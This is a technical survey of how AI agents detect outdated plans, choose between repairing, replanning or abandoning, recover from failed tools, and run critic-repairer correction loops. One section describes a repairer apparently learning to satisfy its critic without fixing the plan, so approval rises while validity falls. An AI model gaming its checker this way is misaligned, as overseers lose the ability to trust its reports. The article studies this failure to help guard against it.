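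The next table shows measurements from replayed workflows with five agents and one relevant fact per action. The researchers simulated mobile network delays and used recorded decisions instead of live model calls, so the measured delays cover only coordination.

| Target changes per action | Traffic: announce / check | Delay: announce / check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.8 / 5.8 KiB | 52 / 143 ms |
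| 1 | 11.6 / 8.1 KiB | 187 / 237 ms |
| 4 | 23.5 / 8.1 KiB | 403 / 231 ms |
| 16 | 65.8 / 8.1 KiB | 1,196 / 227 ms |

At one change per action, checking used less traffic than announcing changes, but it became faster only somewhere between one and four changes per action. An agent that checks has to wait for the owner's answer before every action, even if nothing has changed. Developers therefore can't use the traffic formula to work out which method is faster. Chen and colleagues suggest announcing changes when there is at most about one per action, and checking otherwise.

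Announcing changes in batches reduces the delay but lets agents act on outdated plans. At four changes per action, announcing them only every 16 steps cut the delay to 61 milliseconds, but 291 of 330 actions followed outdated plans.

PlanFence also saves traffic by querying only relevant facts. With 128 shared facts and one relevant to each action, querying all of them took 81.7 KiB per action, while PlanFence took 8.1 KiB. In a smaller test where an action depended on all eight facts, PlanFence had no advantage.

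### Monitoring the reasons behind a plan

Checking the facts behind a plan long predates language-model agents. *Rationale-Based Monitoring for Planning in Dynamic Environments* (Veloso, Pollack and Cox, 1998) describes a planner that records the reasons for its choices and monitors only the facts that influenced them, including facts that led it to reject other plans. The aim is to respond to relevant changes without monitoring everything.

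Suppose a planner wants to land a helicopter in Washington, but the weather there is bad, so it chooses Pittsburgh. The plan also requires loading every package in Pittsburgh. The planner might respond to later changes as follows:

| Change | Possible response |
|---|---|
| Fog closes in on Pittsburgh | Switch to a plan that lands elsewhere |
| The weather clears in Washington | Reconsider landing in Washington |
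| A new package arrives in Pittsburgh | Add steps to load it |
| A package leaves Pittsburgh | Cut the steps that load it |

The clear weather in Washington doesn't make the Pittsburgh plan stale, since that plan still works, but it may make a better plan possible. PlanFence could detect this change only if the planner had linked to the Washington forecast and the application had declared it relevant.

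The new package is harder to detect through record links, because its record didn't exist when the planner wrote the plan, so the plan couldn't link to it. PlanFence can detect the arrival if the application keeps a single list of packages, since the arrival creates a new version of that list. If each package has only its own record, the old plan's links won't show that a new one has arrived.

In small experiments, the 1998 planner switched to shorter plans when a change made them available, and it produced correct plans in cases where planning without monitors gave faulty ones. It monitored facts during planning, so these tests didn't cover a plan that another agent inherits later. Veloso and colleagues did not settle how the planner should decide whether a change is worth acting on.

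### Changes that leave a conclusion standing

Like a version guard, PlanFence reacts to every new version of a declared fact, even if the change makes no difference to the plan. For example, a plan that needs stock in either of two warehouses still works after one sells out if the other has stock, but PlanFence reacts to the change if that warehouse's stock level is a declared fact.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correction matters in a simulated supply chain. An assistant stored yes-or-no conclusions based on several facts, some of them false, and the researchers later corrected the false ones. Only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair.

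They then had a model record only the facts that supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, these links led to only about half of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact, but across all chain lengths they led to 95–100% of the wrong conclusions. The same number of randomly chosen links led to only about two thirds of the wrong conclusions. The model's selection worked because the facts it recorded were nearly always enough to establish the conclusion by themselves. While those facts hold, changes to other facts can't overturn the conclusion.

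With this selection, the assistant had to work out 6.0 conclusions again per run, down from 10.8. But choosing the links with a separate model call used about 100,000 tokens per run with one model and saved only about 2,000 to 2,500. Selection also could save little on a public set of lookup questions, where each step depended on a single fact and almost every change mattered. For an agent with few such alternatives in its plans, linking to every input seems simpler and safer.

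### Premises that no link reveals

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that follows links in the opposite direction, from a fact to whatever was derived from it. When someone withdraws a fact, the system finds everything derived from it, withdraws the resulting beliefs and marks summaries for rebuilding. Like PlanFence, it depends on recorded links, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it never repairs a conclusion whose origin nobody recorded.

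A language model can try to recover the missing links. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that plans a Friday afternoon meeting because the user is free. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon, but not the meeting. The paper's system, StateGraph, checks whether the meeting would still be feasible if the user were no longer free, and links the meeting to the user's availability if it would not be.

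On 50 cases that the researchers wrote, the search for possible links found only 62.5% of the true links. StateGraph withdrew 5.2% of the conclusions it should have kept and missed 10.8% of those it should have withdrawn. The same model proposes and checks the links, so it can make the same mistake twice.

StateAuditor, the system behind the check by Sun and He described earlier, looks for outdated premises in a draft. In the earlier example of weekend outings near Seattle, suppose the user has since mentioned a new apartment in Austin. StateAuditor then works as follows:

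1. It lists the premises in the draft and the question, and compares them with the user's dated messages.
2. It goes through the facts that have changed and asks whether the draft fits each new value.
3. A model proposes a specific change, such as "Seattle to Austin", and quotes an old and a new message as evidence.
4. Ordinary code confirms that each quotation comes from a single message and that the new one is later.
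5. If the draft relies on the old fact, a model rewrites it. If the messages don't settle the matter, the assistant answers and asks the user.

On the STALE questions from Chao and colleagues, the full system scored 73.6%, while an earlier version without steps 3 and 4 scored 68.6%. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the proposed changes, scored 69.2%, so the improvement seems to come from identifying specific changes.

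The code in step 4 checks sources and dates but can't check meaning. In one test, it rejected all 900 proposals with faults such as false quotations or reversed dates. But it accepted all 290 proposals in which both messages were real and in the right order, even though the later one didn't replace the old fact. On a harder set of 120 scenarios, StateAuditor gave no significant improvement.

The full system also rewrote 80% of the drafts when nothing relevant had changed, mostly to add a question for the user. A version that only repaired outdated premises rewrote 3% of them and scored 72.3% on the STALE questions, so it is the better choice if users find needless questions annoying.

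Sun and He tested StateAuditor on written answers, not on plans that call tools. The same method could check whether "order a taxi for 16:30" still makes sense now that the flight leaves at 17:00. PlanFence would miss this problem if the plan had no link to the timetable. But StateAuditor adds about five seconds on average, compared with roughly a quarter of a second for PlanFence, and other facts could change while it runs.

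## Repairing the plan, making a new one or giving up

A failed check stops a bad action, but the agent still has to decide what to do next. It has five main options, which the table applies to the flight example.

| Response | What the agent does | Problem it suits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Makes the same call again | A passing fault | The airline's system is briefly overloaded |
| Repair | Changes the damaged part of the plan and keeps the rest | A changed fact that affects a few steps | The 19:00 flight sells out, but the 20:30 flight has seats |
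| Replan | Makes a new plan from the current state | A changed fact that affects most of the plan | The airline drops its evening flights, but a rival still has some |
| Ask | Puts a choice to the user | A choice that depends on what the user wants or allows | The only seat left costs twice as much |
| Abandon | Stops and explains why | An unachievable goal | The fare forbids cancellation, and the airline won't sell a second ticket |

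Retrying a call can do harm if the call changes something. Suppose the connection drops while the agent is booking a seat. The agent can't tell whether the booking went through, and a second call might charge the traveller twice, so it should look up the booking before trying again.

The best response also depends on how much of the plan the agent has already carried out. Before it cancels the morning ticket, it can give up without leaving the traveller worse off. After that, it should at least try to buy back the old seat or ask for help.

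If an agent runs out of time before finding a plan, the goal may still be achievable. If no plan meets all of the user's requirements, the agent can ask the user whether to relax one, but it shouldn't relax any without asking.

### How repair works

Planning researchers worked on repair long before language models existed. Wilkins (1985), in *Recovering From Execution Errors in SIPE*, describes a planner that keeps as much of the old plan as is reasonable. It works in four steps:

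1. Find out what has changed.
2. Work out which parts of the plan this breaks, and whether it allows any shortcuts.
3. Fix those parts, for example by deleting some steps and inserting others.
4. Check that the fixes don't conflict with the rest of the plan.

If the 19:00 flight sells out before the agent cancels anything, the agent can substitute the 20:30 flight in the booking and the confirmation, since only those steps depend on the 19:00 flight. In the last step, it might find that the traveller's taxi will now arrive too early at the other end. SIPE could find the affected steps quickly because it recorded the purpose of each step. Wilkins warned that sometimes a planner can reuse very little of the old plan, and can instead solve the original problem again from the new state.

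Two early systems used language models to repair plans. In CAPE (2022), software gives the model the failed precondition of a robot's action, and the model suggests a step to correct it. If a robot can't take out the milk because the fridge is closed, the model might suggest opening it. (GAVEL's automatic edits, described earlier, make this kind of repair without another call to the model.) In AdaPlanner (2023), the model writes its plan as code that includes tests of what it expects to observe. If a test fails, the model revises the plan and resumes partway through.

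### Does keeping the old plan save work?

Changing a plan sounds easier than making a new one, but in the worst case it isn't. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved this by comparing two questions:

- Does any plan reach the goal?
- Given an old plan for another problem and a number $k$, does any plan reach the new goal while keeping at least $k$ steps of the old one?

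If $k$ is zero, the second question is the same as the first, so a method that could always answer the second quickly could also answer the first quickly. In general, the two questions are equally hard. But for some restricted kinds of problem, planning from scratch is fast while keeping a given number of old steps is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is always fast. This is true even if the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact. The extra difficulty comes from having to choose which steps to keep.

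These results concern the worst case, so repair may still be faster in practice. Nebel and Koehler concluded that a planner shouldn't be required to keep as many of the old plan's steps as possible just to save effort. That requirement makes sense when a plan fails partway through and keeping existing commitments is important.

Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that keeping a new plan close to the old one is valuable in itself. They called this closeness plan stability. One can measure the distance between an old plan $P$ and a new plan $P'$ by counting the actions that appear in only one of them:

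$$D(P,P') = |P \setminus P'| + |P' \setminus P|.$$

Replacing one booking with another gives a distance of 2, one for the action removed and one for the action added.

Fox and colleagues found that repair preserved more of the old plan than replanning did, and could also be faster. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) cites their results from one set of planning problems, where repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the original plan's first step, compared with 66.0% for replanning. Repair's advantage grew with the size of the problem.

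### A test on disrupted trips

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compared these approaches on trips that a traveller had already accepted. The researchers made a flight, hotel or attraction unavailable, then used each method to revise the trip. The revised trip had to meet all the original requirements, including the budget and a workable timetable.

In 500 cases, one thing became unavailable. A valid revision existed for 375 of these. In the other 125, the missing hotel was one that the user required, so the correct response was to report the conflict. In a further 200 cases, all solvable, two or three things became unavailable at once. The researchers tested three methods:

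- **Full replanning:** A language model extracts the requirements from the user's request in one call. Z3, a program that solves systems of constraints, then builds a new trip without trying to keep anything from the old one.
- **Hierarchical repair:** A program called IPyHOPPER, one of the methods covered by *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), arranges the trip as a tree of tasks and subtasks. It finds the action that fails and makes a new plan for a task that contains it. If that doesn't work, it moves up to a larger task. It uses no language model.
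- **Local editing:** A language model adds, replaces or deletes items in the accepted trip. It gets two rounds for one disruption and one more round for each additional disruption.

The next table gives the results for single disruptions. The last two columns cover successful revisions only.

| Method | Model | All cases | Solvable trips revised | Conflicts recognised | Edits | Old trip kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
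| Full replanning | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0% | 96.0% | 100% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Full replanning | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.6% | 90.1% | 68.0% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Full replanning | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 91.0% | 88.5% | 98.4% | 6.6 | 65% |
| Hierarchical repair | None | 96.8% | 95.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Local editing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 83.7% | 100% | 1.0 | 93% |
| Local editing | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.6% | 84.8% | 100% | 1.0 | 92% |
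| Local editing | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 67.0% | 73.3% | 48.0% | 1.0 | 92% |

Full replanning with Gemini found a valid trip in 485 cases and hierarchical repair in 484, but replanning made more than six times as many changes. The gap was just as wide on the 346 trips that both methods revised successfully. This is partly due to the design of the test, which didn't require the solver to preserve the old trip. A solver that penalised changes would presumably make fewer.

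With DeepSeek, full replanning revised more of the solvable trips than local editing, but its overall score was lower because it missed 40 of the 125 conflicts. These conflicts all involved a required hotel, so they don't show whether a method can recognise unachievable goals in general.

The ranking changed when several things went wrong at once. Each cell in the four middle columns is out of 50.

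| Method | Model | All cases | Flight and hotel | Flight and attraction | Hotel and attraction | All three | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | Gemini | 93.0% | 47 | 44 | 49 | 46 | 9.1 |
| Full replanning | DeepSeek | 85.5% | 41 | 42 | 48 | 40 | 9.1 |
| Full replanning | Qwen | 84.0% | 41 | 41 | 46 | 40 | 9.0 |
| Hierarchical repair | None | 89.0% | 47 | 41 | 49 | 41 | 2.2 |
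| Local editing | Gemini | 67.0% | 46 | 36 | 33 | 19 | 2.1 |
| Local editing | DeepSeek | 75.5% | 37 | 46 | 36 | 32 | 2.2 |
| Local editing | Qwen | 67.0% | 31 | 37 | 42 | 24 | 2.2 |

Full replanning with Gemini now succeeded on 186 trips, compared with 178 for hierarchical repair. However, 12 of hierarchical repair's 22 failures were timeouts, so a longer time limit might have narrowed the gap. With either of the other models, full replanning did worse than hierarchical repair. These cases averaged 2.25 disruptions each, and hierarchical repair still made only about one change per disruption. It kept 87% of the old trip, compared with 57% for full replanning.

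The methods also differ in cost. This table uses the Gemini versions of the two methods that need a language model. Each cell gives the figure for single disruptions, then the one for multiple disruptions.

| Method | Tokens per case | Median time | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 1,369 / 1,594 | 3.9 / 4.5 s | 5.1 / 6.5 s |
| Hierarchical repair | 0 / 0 | 2.0 / 2.3 s | 2.1 / 20.2 s |
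| Local editing | 23,469 / 67,631 | 13.0 / 30.8 s | 14.2 / 31.6 s |

Hierarchical repair was usually the fastest, but the 12 timeouts, at 300 seconds each, raised its mean time for multiple disruptions. Local editing made few changes but used 17 to 42 times as many tokens as full replanning.

Hierarchical repair looks like the best choice for trips like these if other people rely on the plan and an occasional long delay is acceptable. But the three methods differ in the feedback they receive, the options they consider and their time limits, so the results don't isolate the effect of repairing instead of replanning. The task was also easier than changing a plan in the middle of a real trip, because the researchers told each method what had become unavailable and no traveller had set off yet.

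### A threshold for repair

Tewari, writing in November 2026, turns the choice between repairing, replanning and abandoning into a calculation. Suppose a plan has $n$ steps left and the damage affects a share $d$ of them. The calculation uses these quantities:

- $V$ is the value of completing the task with the best plan now available.
- $W$ is the value of giving up, for example by handing the task to a person.
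- $c_R(d)$ is the cost of repair, and $\Delta(d)$ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best one. Both grow with the damage.
- $c_P$ is the cost of making a new plan, whatever the damage.
- $\delta_R(d)$ and $\delta_P$ measure how much repair and replanning change the plan, per remaining step. Repair never changes more than replanning does.
- $\sigma$ is the cost of each change to people or other agents who rely on the plan.

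The three options are then worth

$$
\begin{aligned}
U_{\text{repair}} &= V - \Delta(d) - c_R(d) - \sigma n\,\delta_R(d),\\
U_{\text{replan}} &= V - c_P - \sigma n\,\delta_P,\\
U_{\text{abandon}} &= W.
\end{aligned}
$$

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the advantage of repair over replanning:

$$c_P - c_R(d) - \Delta(d) + \sigma n\,\big(\delta_P - \delta_R(d)\big).$$

The advantage of repair over replanning is positive when there is no damage, because repair then uses no resources and making a new plan uses some. The advantage falls as the damage grows, so it can reach zero only once, at a threshold $d^*$. The agent should repair the plan when the damage is below this threshold and replan when it is above. If the advantage never reaches zero, repair is always better than replanning. If both options are worth less than $W$, the agent should give up.

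Here is an example with invented numbers. A plan has 12 steps left, with $c_R(d)=4d$, $\Delta(d)=6d$, $c_P=3$, $\delta_R(d)=0.25d$ and $\delta_P=0.75$. If nobody else relies on the plan, $\sigma$ is zero and the advantage of repair is $3-10d$, so the agent should repair the plan if the damage affects less than 30% of the steps. If others do rely on it and $\sigma$ is 0.5 per change, the advantage becomes $7.5-11.5d$ and the threshold rises to about 65%.

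Suppose that completing the task is worth 20 and handing it to a person is worth 15. If each change still subtracts 0.5, a new plan is worth $20-3-4.5=12.5$, which is less than 15, so the agent should never replan. Repair is worth $20-11.5d$, which is more than 15 until the damage reaches about 43%, so the agent should repair the plan below that level and hand over the task above it.

### How damage spreads

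The effect of one broken step depends on how many later steps rely on it. In a chain of $n$ steps, where each step needs the one before, breaking the first affects all $n$ and breaking the last affects only itself. If every step is equally likely to break, the average number affected, including the broken step, is

$$\frac{n+1}{2}.$$

For a chain of 12 steps, this is 6.5. If the plan instead has $w$ separate chains of equal length, damage can't spread from one chain to another, and the average is

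$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{n}{w}+1\right).$$

For three chains of four steps, the average is 2.5. In general, it is $1+R/n$, where $R$ is the number of pairs of steps in which one depends on the other, directly or through other steps. The single chain has 66 such pairs, and the three shorter chains have 18 in total.

With the 30% threshold from the example, the agent should replan when a break affects four or more of the 12 steps. In the single chain, this happens if any of the first nine steps breaks. In the three shorter chains, it happens only if the first step of a chain breaks. An agent can therefore make its plans easier to repair by avoiding needless dependencies between steps.

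These counts are for the worst case. If the agent can replace a broken step with another that has the same effect, the later steps still work. This seems to have been common in the travel tests, where a successful hierarchical repair of a single disruption took only one edit.

### When new plans are cheap

Language models are reducing the effort needed to make new plans, which lowers the threshold for replanning. In the example with $\sigma=0$, the threshold falls from 30% to zero when making a new plan takes no effort. Any repair would then take some effort or give a slightly worse result, so by the agent's own measure, it does best to make a new plan after every disturbance.

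However, other people may rely on the old plan. A colleague may have scheduled a meeting around the evening flight, and a manager may have approved the price. An agent that keeps switching to slightly better flights can upset these arrangements each time. If the agent applies a penalty of 0.5 per change, the threshold in the example stays at 39% even when making a new plan takes no effort. Tewari therefore recommends that developers penalize the agent for each change to the plan.

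Tewari also considers repeated disruptions, assuming that each repair makes the plan slightly less efficient to run. The best policy is then to tolerate small mismatches, repair larger ones, and make a new plan once repairs have accumulated.

This is a theory without new experiments, by an author at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm. Tewari's computer checks found no violations of the mathematical results, but they can't show whether the assumptions fit real agents. The travel tests give only loose support. Full replanning did overtake hierarchical repair when more went wrong, as the theory predicts, but only with one of the three models and by eight trips. To use the rule, developers would also have to set $\sigma$ and estimate how much worse a repaired plan is, and the agent would have to know how far the damage extends. (A later section covers when it is worth measuring the damage.)

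### Responding to a failed tool

Rules for choosing a response only help an agent that notices the problem. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (June 2026) tested nine models on 400 tasks that each required a series of tool calls. The tools were simulated, so the researchers could control which one failed and how. Some faults produced an error message, while others produced a correctly formatted but nonsensical result, such as a negative number of items in stock. Each kind of fault could be temporary or permanent.

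The table gives the average share of faults from which the models recovered when their instructions warned them that tools might fail.

| What the tool returns | Duration | Right response | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| An error message | Passing | Retry | 81% |
| An error message | Permanent | Use another tool, or stop if there is none | 38% |
| A wrong result | Passing | Notice it, then retry | 28% |
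| A wrong result | Permanent | Notice it, then use another tool or stop | 18% |

The models were reliable only at retrying after an error message. They recovered most often when another tool could directly replace the failed one. They did worse when there was no alternative or when there were several complicated ones.

The warning helped every model, but not enough to make up for the faults. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks when every tool worked. With faults, it completed 22% without the warning and 42% with it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with the warning, at 46%.

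Larger models may not solve this by themselves. Among the six open models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 percentage points in ordinary task success but only 5 points in recovery. (Six models are too few for a precise estimate.)

### Revising a plan on live websites

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, March 2026) tested agents that decided whether to repair a plan or replace it, using 104 tasks on live websites. When an agent repeatedly failed at one part of its plan, the model judged whether the plan could be repaired. If so, the agent continued from the last part that had worked. Otherwise, it made a new plan. Each agent could revise its plan only once.

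With GPT-5 nano, this single revision substantially raised the share of tasks completed, although the revised plans matched human plans less closely. When the model planned in plain English, the share of its steps that matched a step in a human plan fell from 70.6% to 65.0%. Aghzal and colleagues think the revised plans worked better because the agent had explored the site by then. Their results don't separate repaired plans from replacements, so they don't show whether the model was right to repair or replace each plan.

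A better plan also can't make up for an agent's trouble with individual actions. Even with plans based on human annotations, GPT-5 nano completed only 36.4% of tasks. When asked to find deals at an amusement park, it failed three times to select the park from a menu. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most trouble with such actions, gained very little from replanning.

### Revising a plan again and again

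*AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, June 2026) tests what happens when an agent has to revise a plan several times. It gave ten models 307 household tasks, each with about 40 hidden constraints. For example, a model might have to remove the wrinkles from a suit without an iron, for a user worried about very hot tools. The model learned of a constraint only by proposing a plan that broke it, and then had to try again. Other language models judged whether each plan met the constraints and whether it would work.

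| Model | Final plan met every constraint | Final plan also passed the quality check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.7% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1% | 17.9% |

Many plans broke no constraints but still failed the quality check. For example, a model that has ruled out every hot tool may end up with a method that leaves the suit wrinkled. Effectiveness and physical plausibility had the lowest average scores, and these tended to fall as more constraints emerged.

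Some models also kept breaking constraints that were already known, which on average ended 18% of tasks early. Listing all known constraints in every prompt helped the models follow them, but raised the final success rate by less than three percentage points for three of the four models tested.

Liu and colleagues then told four models which parts of the quality check their plans had failed, and let them revise the plans up to six more times. The share of successful plans rose by about 10 percentage points, but the share that met every constraint fell by about 20 points for the two proprietary models and 40 points for the two open ones. The researchers suggest that the models focused on the latest criticism and stopped accounting for constraints they had already met.

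## When repeated checking and repair make a plan worse

The plans that models revised in AdaPlanBench had faults to fix, but a critic can also reject a faultless plan, and a repair may then break it.

For example, a critic of the flight plan might overlook the airline's rule against holding two tickets for the same route and object that cancelling the old ticket first is risky. The repairer, a model that revises the plan in response, would then move the booking ahead of the cancellation. The critic would approve the new order, but the airline would refuse the booking because the old ticket was still active.

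Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, recorded a similar sequence on a school mathematics problem. The first answer, 75 dollars, was correct, but only four of the critic's eight votes accepted it. The repairer changed the answer to 40 dollars, which got six votes. (To provoke mistakes, the researchers had changed a number in the repairer's copy of the problem.)

### Early tests of self-correction

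*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after it reviewed and revised its answers once without outside information, and to 89.0% after a second round. Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the researchers stopped the process as soon as an answer was right, but that requires knowing the right answers.

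GPT-4 initially got only nine of the 200 sample problems wrong. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, calculates from the totals that the first round must have changed between 8 and 17 correct answers to wrong ones.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 proposed solutions and criticised them for up to 15 rounds. For comparison, a program that always judged correctly criticised GPT-4's solutions instead and reported the first error.

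| Task | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Program as critic | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 15% |
| Blocksworld with disguised names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 97% |
| Colouring a graph | 16% | 2% | 37% | 96% |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 5% | 3% | 38% | 21% |

GPT-4's criticism helped only on ordinary Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected the smallest share of correct solutions. On graph colouring, it rejected nearly every correct solution and then produced worse ones until it ran out of rounds. The program was useful even when it gave no feedback. On every task except ordinary Blocksworld, GPT-4 did better when it answered the same question up to 25 times and the program picked out a correct answer than when it got 15 rounds of feedback.

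### Self-correction in newer models

Later work found that a model can criticise plans well if it has explicit rules to check them against. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) told the critic to go through a plan action by action, test each precondition and write down the resulting state. This raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's share of valid Blocksworld plans from 49.8% to 89.3%. A majority vote of five critiques brought the results close to those with the validator VAL as critic. The method did not improve the smaller Gemma 2 27B's results on Blocksworld.

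*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. In one test, the models had to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, so they could easily check an answer. In the other, they answered hard multiple-choice reasoning questions. The table gives the percentage of all answers that a second attempt fixed or broke.

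| Model | Logical conditions: fixed / broken | Reasoning questions: fixed / broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0.0 | 12.8 / 13.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 7.0 / 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 15.5 / 9.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 2.9 |
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 8.5 / 9.8 |

Second attempts almost never made a correct answer to the logical conditions wrong, but on the reasoning questions they made enough correct answers wrong to offset much or all of the gain from correcting others.

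Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models. Always accepting a model's second answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on reading comprehension, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. On reading comprehension, pressing the models harder to change their answers ruined more correct answers than it fixed incorrect ones. A model may treat criticism as an order to change its answer. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a chemistry model abandoned 22–32% of its correct answers when told they were wrong, and fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones.

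Results for newer models vary. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), where models took a second look at astronomical observations, Claude Opus 4.7 corrected many mistakes with no visible damage, while GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning had a damage rate of 30%. These tests of newer models are only indirect evidence about agents, because none of them used plans that call tools.

Some apparent self-correction is just better formatting. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a second attempt raised the Hy3 model's score on school mathematics by eight points, but the whole gain could have come from answers that the grader couldn't read the first time.

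### When repair stops helping

Wu and colleagues describe a loop of critic and repairer with four rates:

- $\rho_0$, false acceptance: the chance that the critic accepts an invalid plan.
- $\rho_1$, false rejection: the chance that the critic rejects a valid plan.
- $\alpha$, repair: the chance that a revision makes an invalid plan valid.
- $\beta$, damage: the chance that a revision makes a valid plan invalid.

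Let $b$ be the probability that the current plan is valid. After one revision, the probability is

$$b' = (1-\beta)b + \alpha(1-b),$$

so the expected gain is

$$b' - b = \alpha(1-b) - \beta b.$$

The first term is the benefit of fixing an invalid plan and the second is the cost of damaging a valid one. The gain is positive only if

$$b < \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The critic's error rates don't appear in this limit. They affect only how accurately the agent can estimate $b$.

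Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.3 and $\beta$ is 0.1, which puts the limit at 75%. If 90 of 100 plans are valid and the repairer revises all 100, it breaks 9 valid plans and fixes 3 invalid ones, leaving 84 valid. A second round leaves about 80. Each round multiplies the gap between the share of valid plans and 75% by $1-\alpha-\beta$, or 0.6. If only 50 plans are valid at the start, the same repairer raises the number to 60 and then 66.

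The better the planner, the harder it is for repair to help. Reitich calculates that when 75% of answers are correct, revision improves accuracy only if it fixes wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils correct ones. When 95% are correct, the first rate has to be more than 19 times the second.

Most real loops revise a plan only if the critic rejects it, which reduces the damage. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) gives a formula for this case. In the notation used here, the limit becomes

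$$\frac{(1-\rho_0)\alpha}{(1-\rho_0)\alpha+\rho_1\beta}.$$

If the critic rejects 20% of valid plans and accepts 20% of invalid ones, the limit in the example rises from 75% to about 92%. Of the 90 valid plans, the critic rejects 18, and the repairer breaks 1.8 of those on average. Of the 10 invalid plans, the critic rejects 8, and the repairer fixes 2.4 of those on average, so the number of valid plans rises slightly, to 90.6. But a critic that rejects 96% of valid plans, as GPT-4 did with graph colourings, gives them almost no protection from the repairer. A validator with a correct model of the world never rejects a valid plan, so the repairer cannot break one.

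### Why approval can rise as plans get worse

A developer usually sees how many plans the critic accepts, not how many are valid. If a share $Q$ of the plans is valid, the critic accepts a share

$$A = (1-\rho_1)Q + \rho_0(1-Q).$$

If the critic does better than chance and its error rates stay the same, $A$ falls when $Q$ falls. But the error rates can change, perhaps because the repairer learns from the feedback how to satisfy the critic without fixing the plan. The table uses invented error rates for the critic to continue the example in which the repairer revises every plan.

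| | Valid | False acceptance | False rejection | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 90% | 20% | 20% | 74% |
| After one round | 84% | 40% | 10% | 82% |
| After two rounds | 80% | 60% | 5% | 88% |

The share of plans the critic approves rises by 14 percentage points, while the share that are valid falls by 10 points. If the critic's error rates had stayed constant, its approval rate would have fallen to 68%.

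### Using votes to decide when to stop

Wu and colleagues' stopping rule, VRR-Stop, estimates whether each plan is valid from several votes by the same critic. Suppose the critic votes $M$ times and accepts the plan $S$ times. The odds that the plan is valid, which were $b/(1-b)$ before the votes, become

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\left(\frac{1-\rho_1}{\rho_0}\right)^{S}\left(\frac{\rho_1}{1-\rho_0}\right)^{M-S}.$$

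For example, if the critic accepts 80% of valid plans and 40% of invalid ones, each acceptance doubles the odds that the plan is valid and each rejection divides them by three. If a plan starts with a 50% chance of being valid, six acceptances out of eight raise this to 88%, while five raise it only to 54%. With the 75% limit from the example, the agent should use the plan after six acceptances and revise it after five. Revision would raise the chance from 54% to about 63%, and the next eight votes would update that figure.

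Developers need the four rates to use the rule. Wu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from up to 300 revisions whose results they had checked. They estimated $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ from repeated votes alone, by assuming that the plans fell into two groups with different acceptance rates.

This method fails if the critic accepts valid and invalid plans about equally often. Wu and colleagues measure how well a critic distinguishes them with $J = 1-\rho_0-\rho_1$, which is 1 for a perfect critic and 0 for one that does no better than chance. When $J$ is close to zero, they recommend a fallback called VRR-Guard, which needs no estimated rates. It keeps the current best plan unless a new one gets at least five more votes than the current plan, out of a possible eight. A first plan with four or more votes can therefore never be replaced, because a new plan would need at least nine.

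### What the experiments found

Wu and colleagues compared both methods with two baselines, one that kept the first answer and one that revised every answer five times regardless of the votes. In the stress tests, they changed a number or condition in the repairer's copy of each problem but gave the critic the original. The table gives the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| Task and model | No repair | Five rounds | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
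|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| The same under stress, Qwen2.5-3B | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
| The same under stress, Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5 | 7.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| The same under stress, Mistral-7B | 50.7 | 4.7 | 46.3 | 48.7 |
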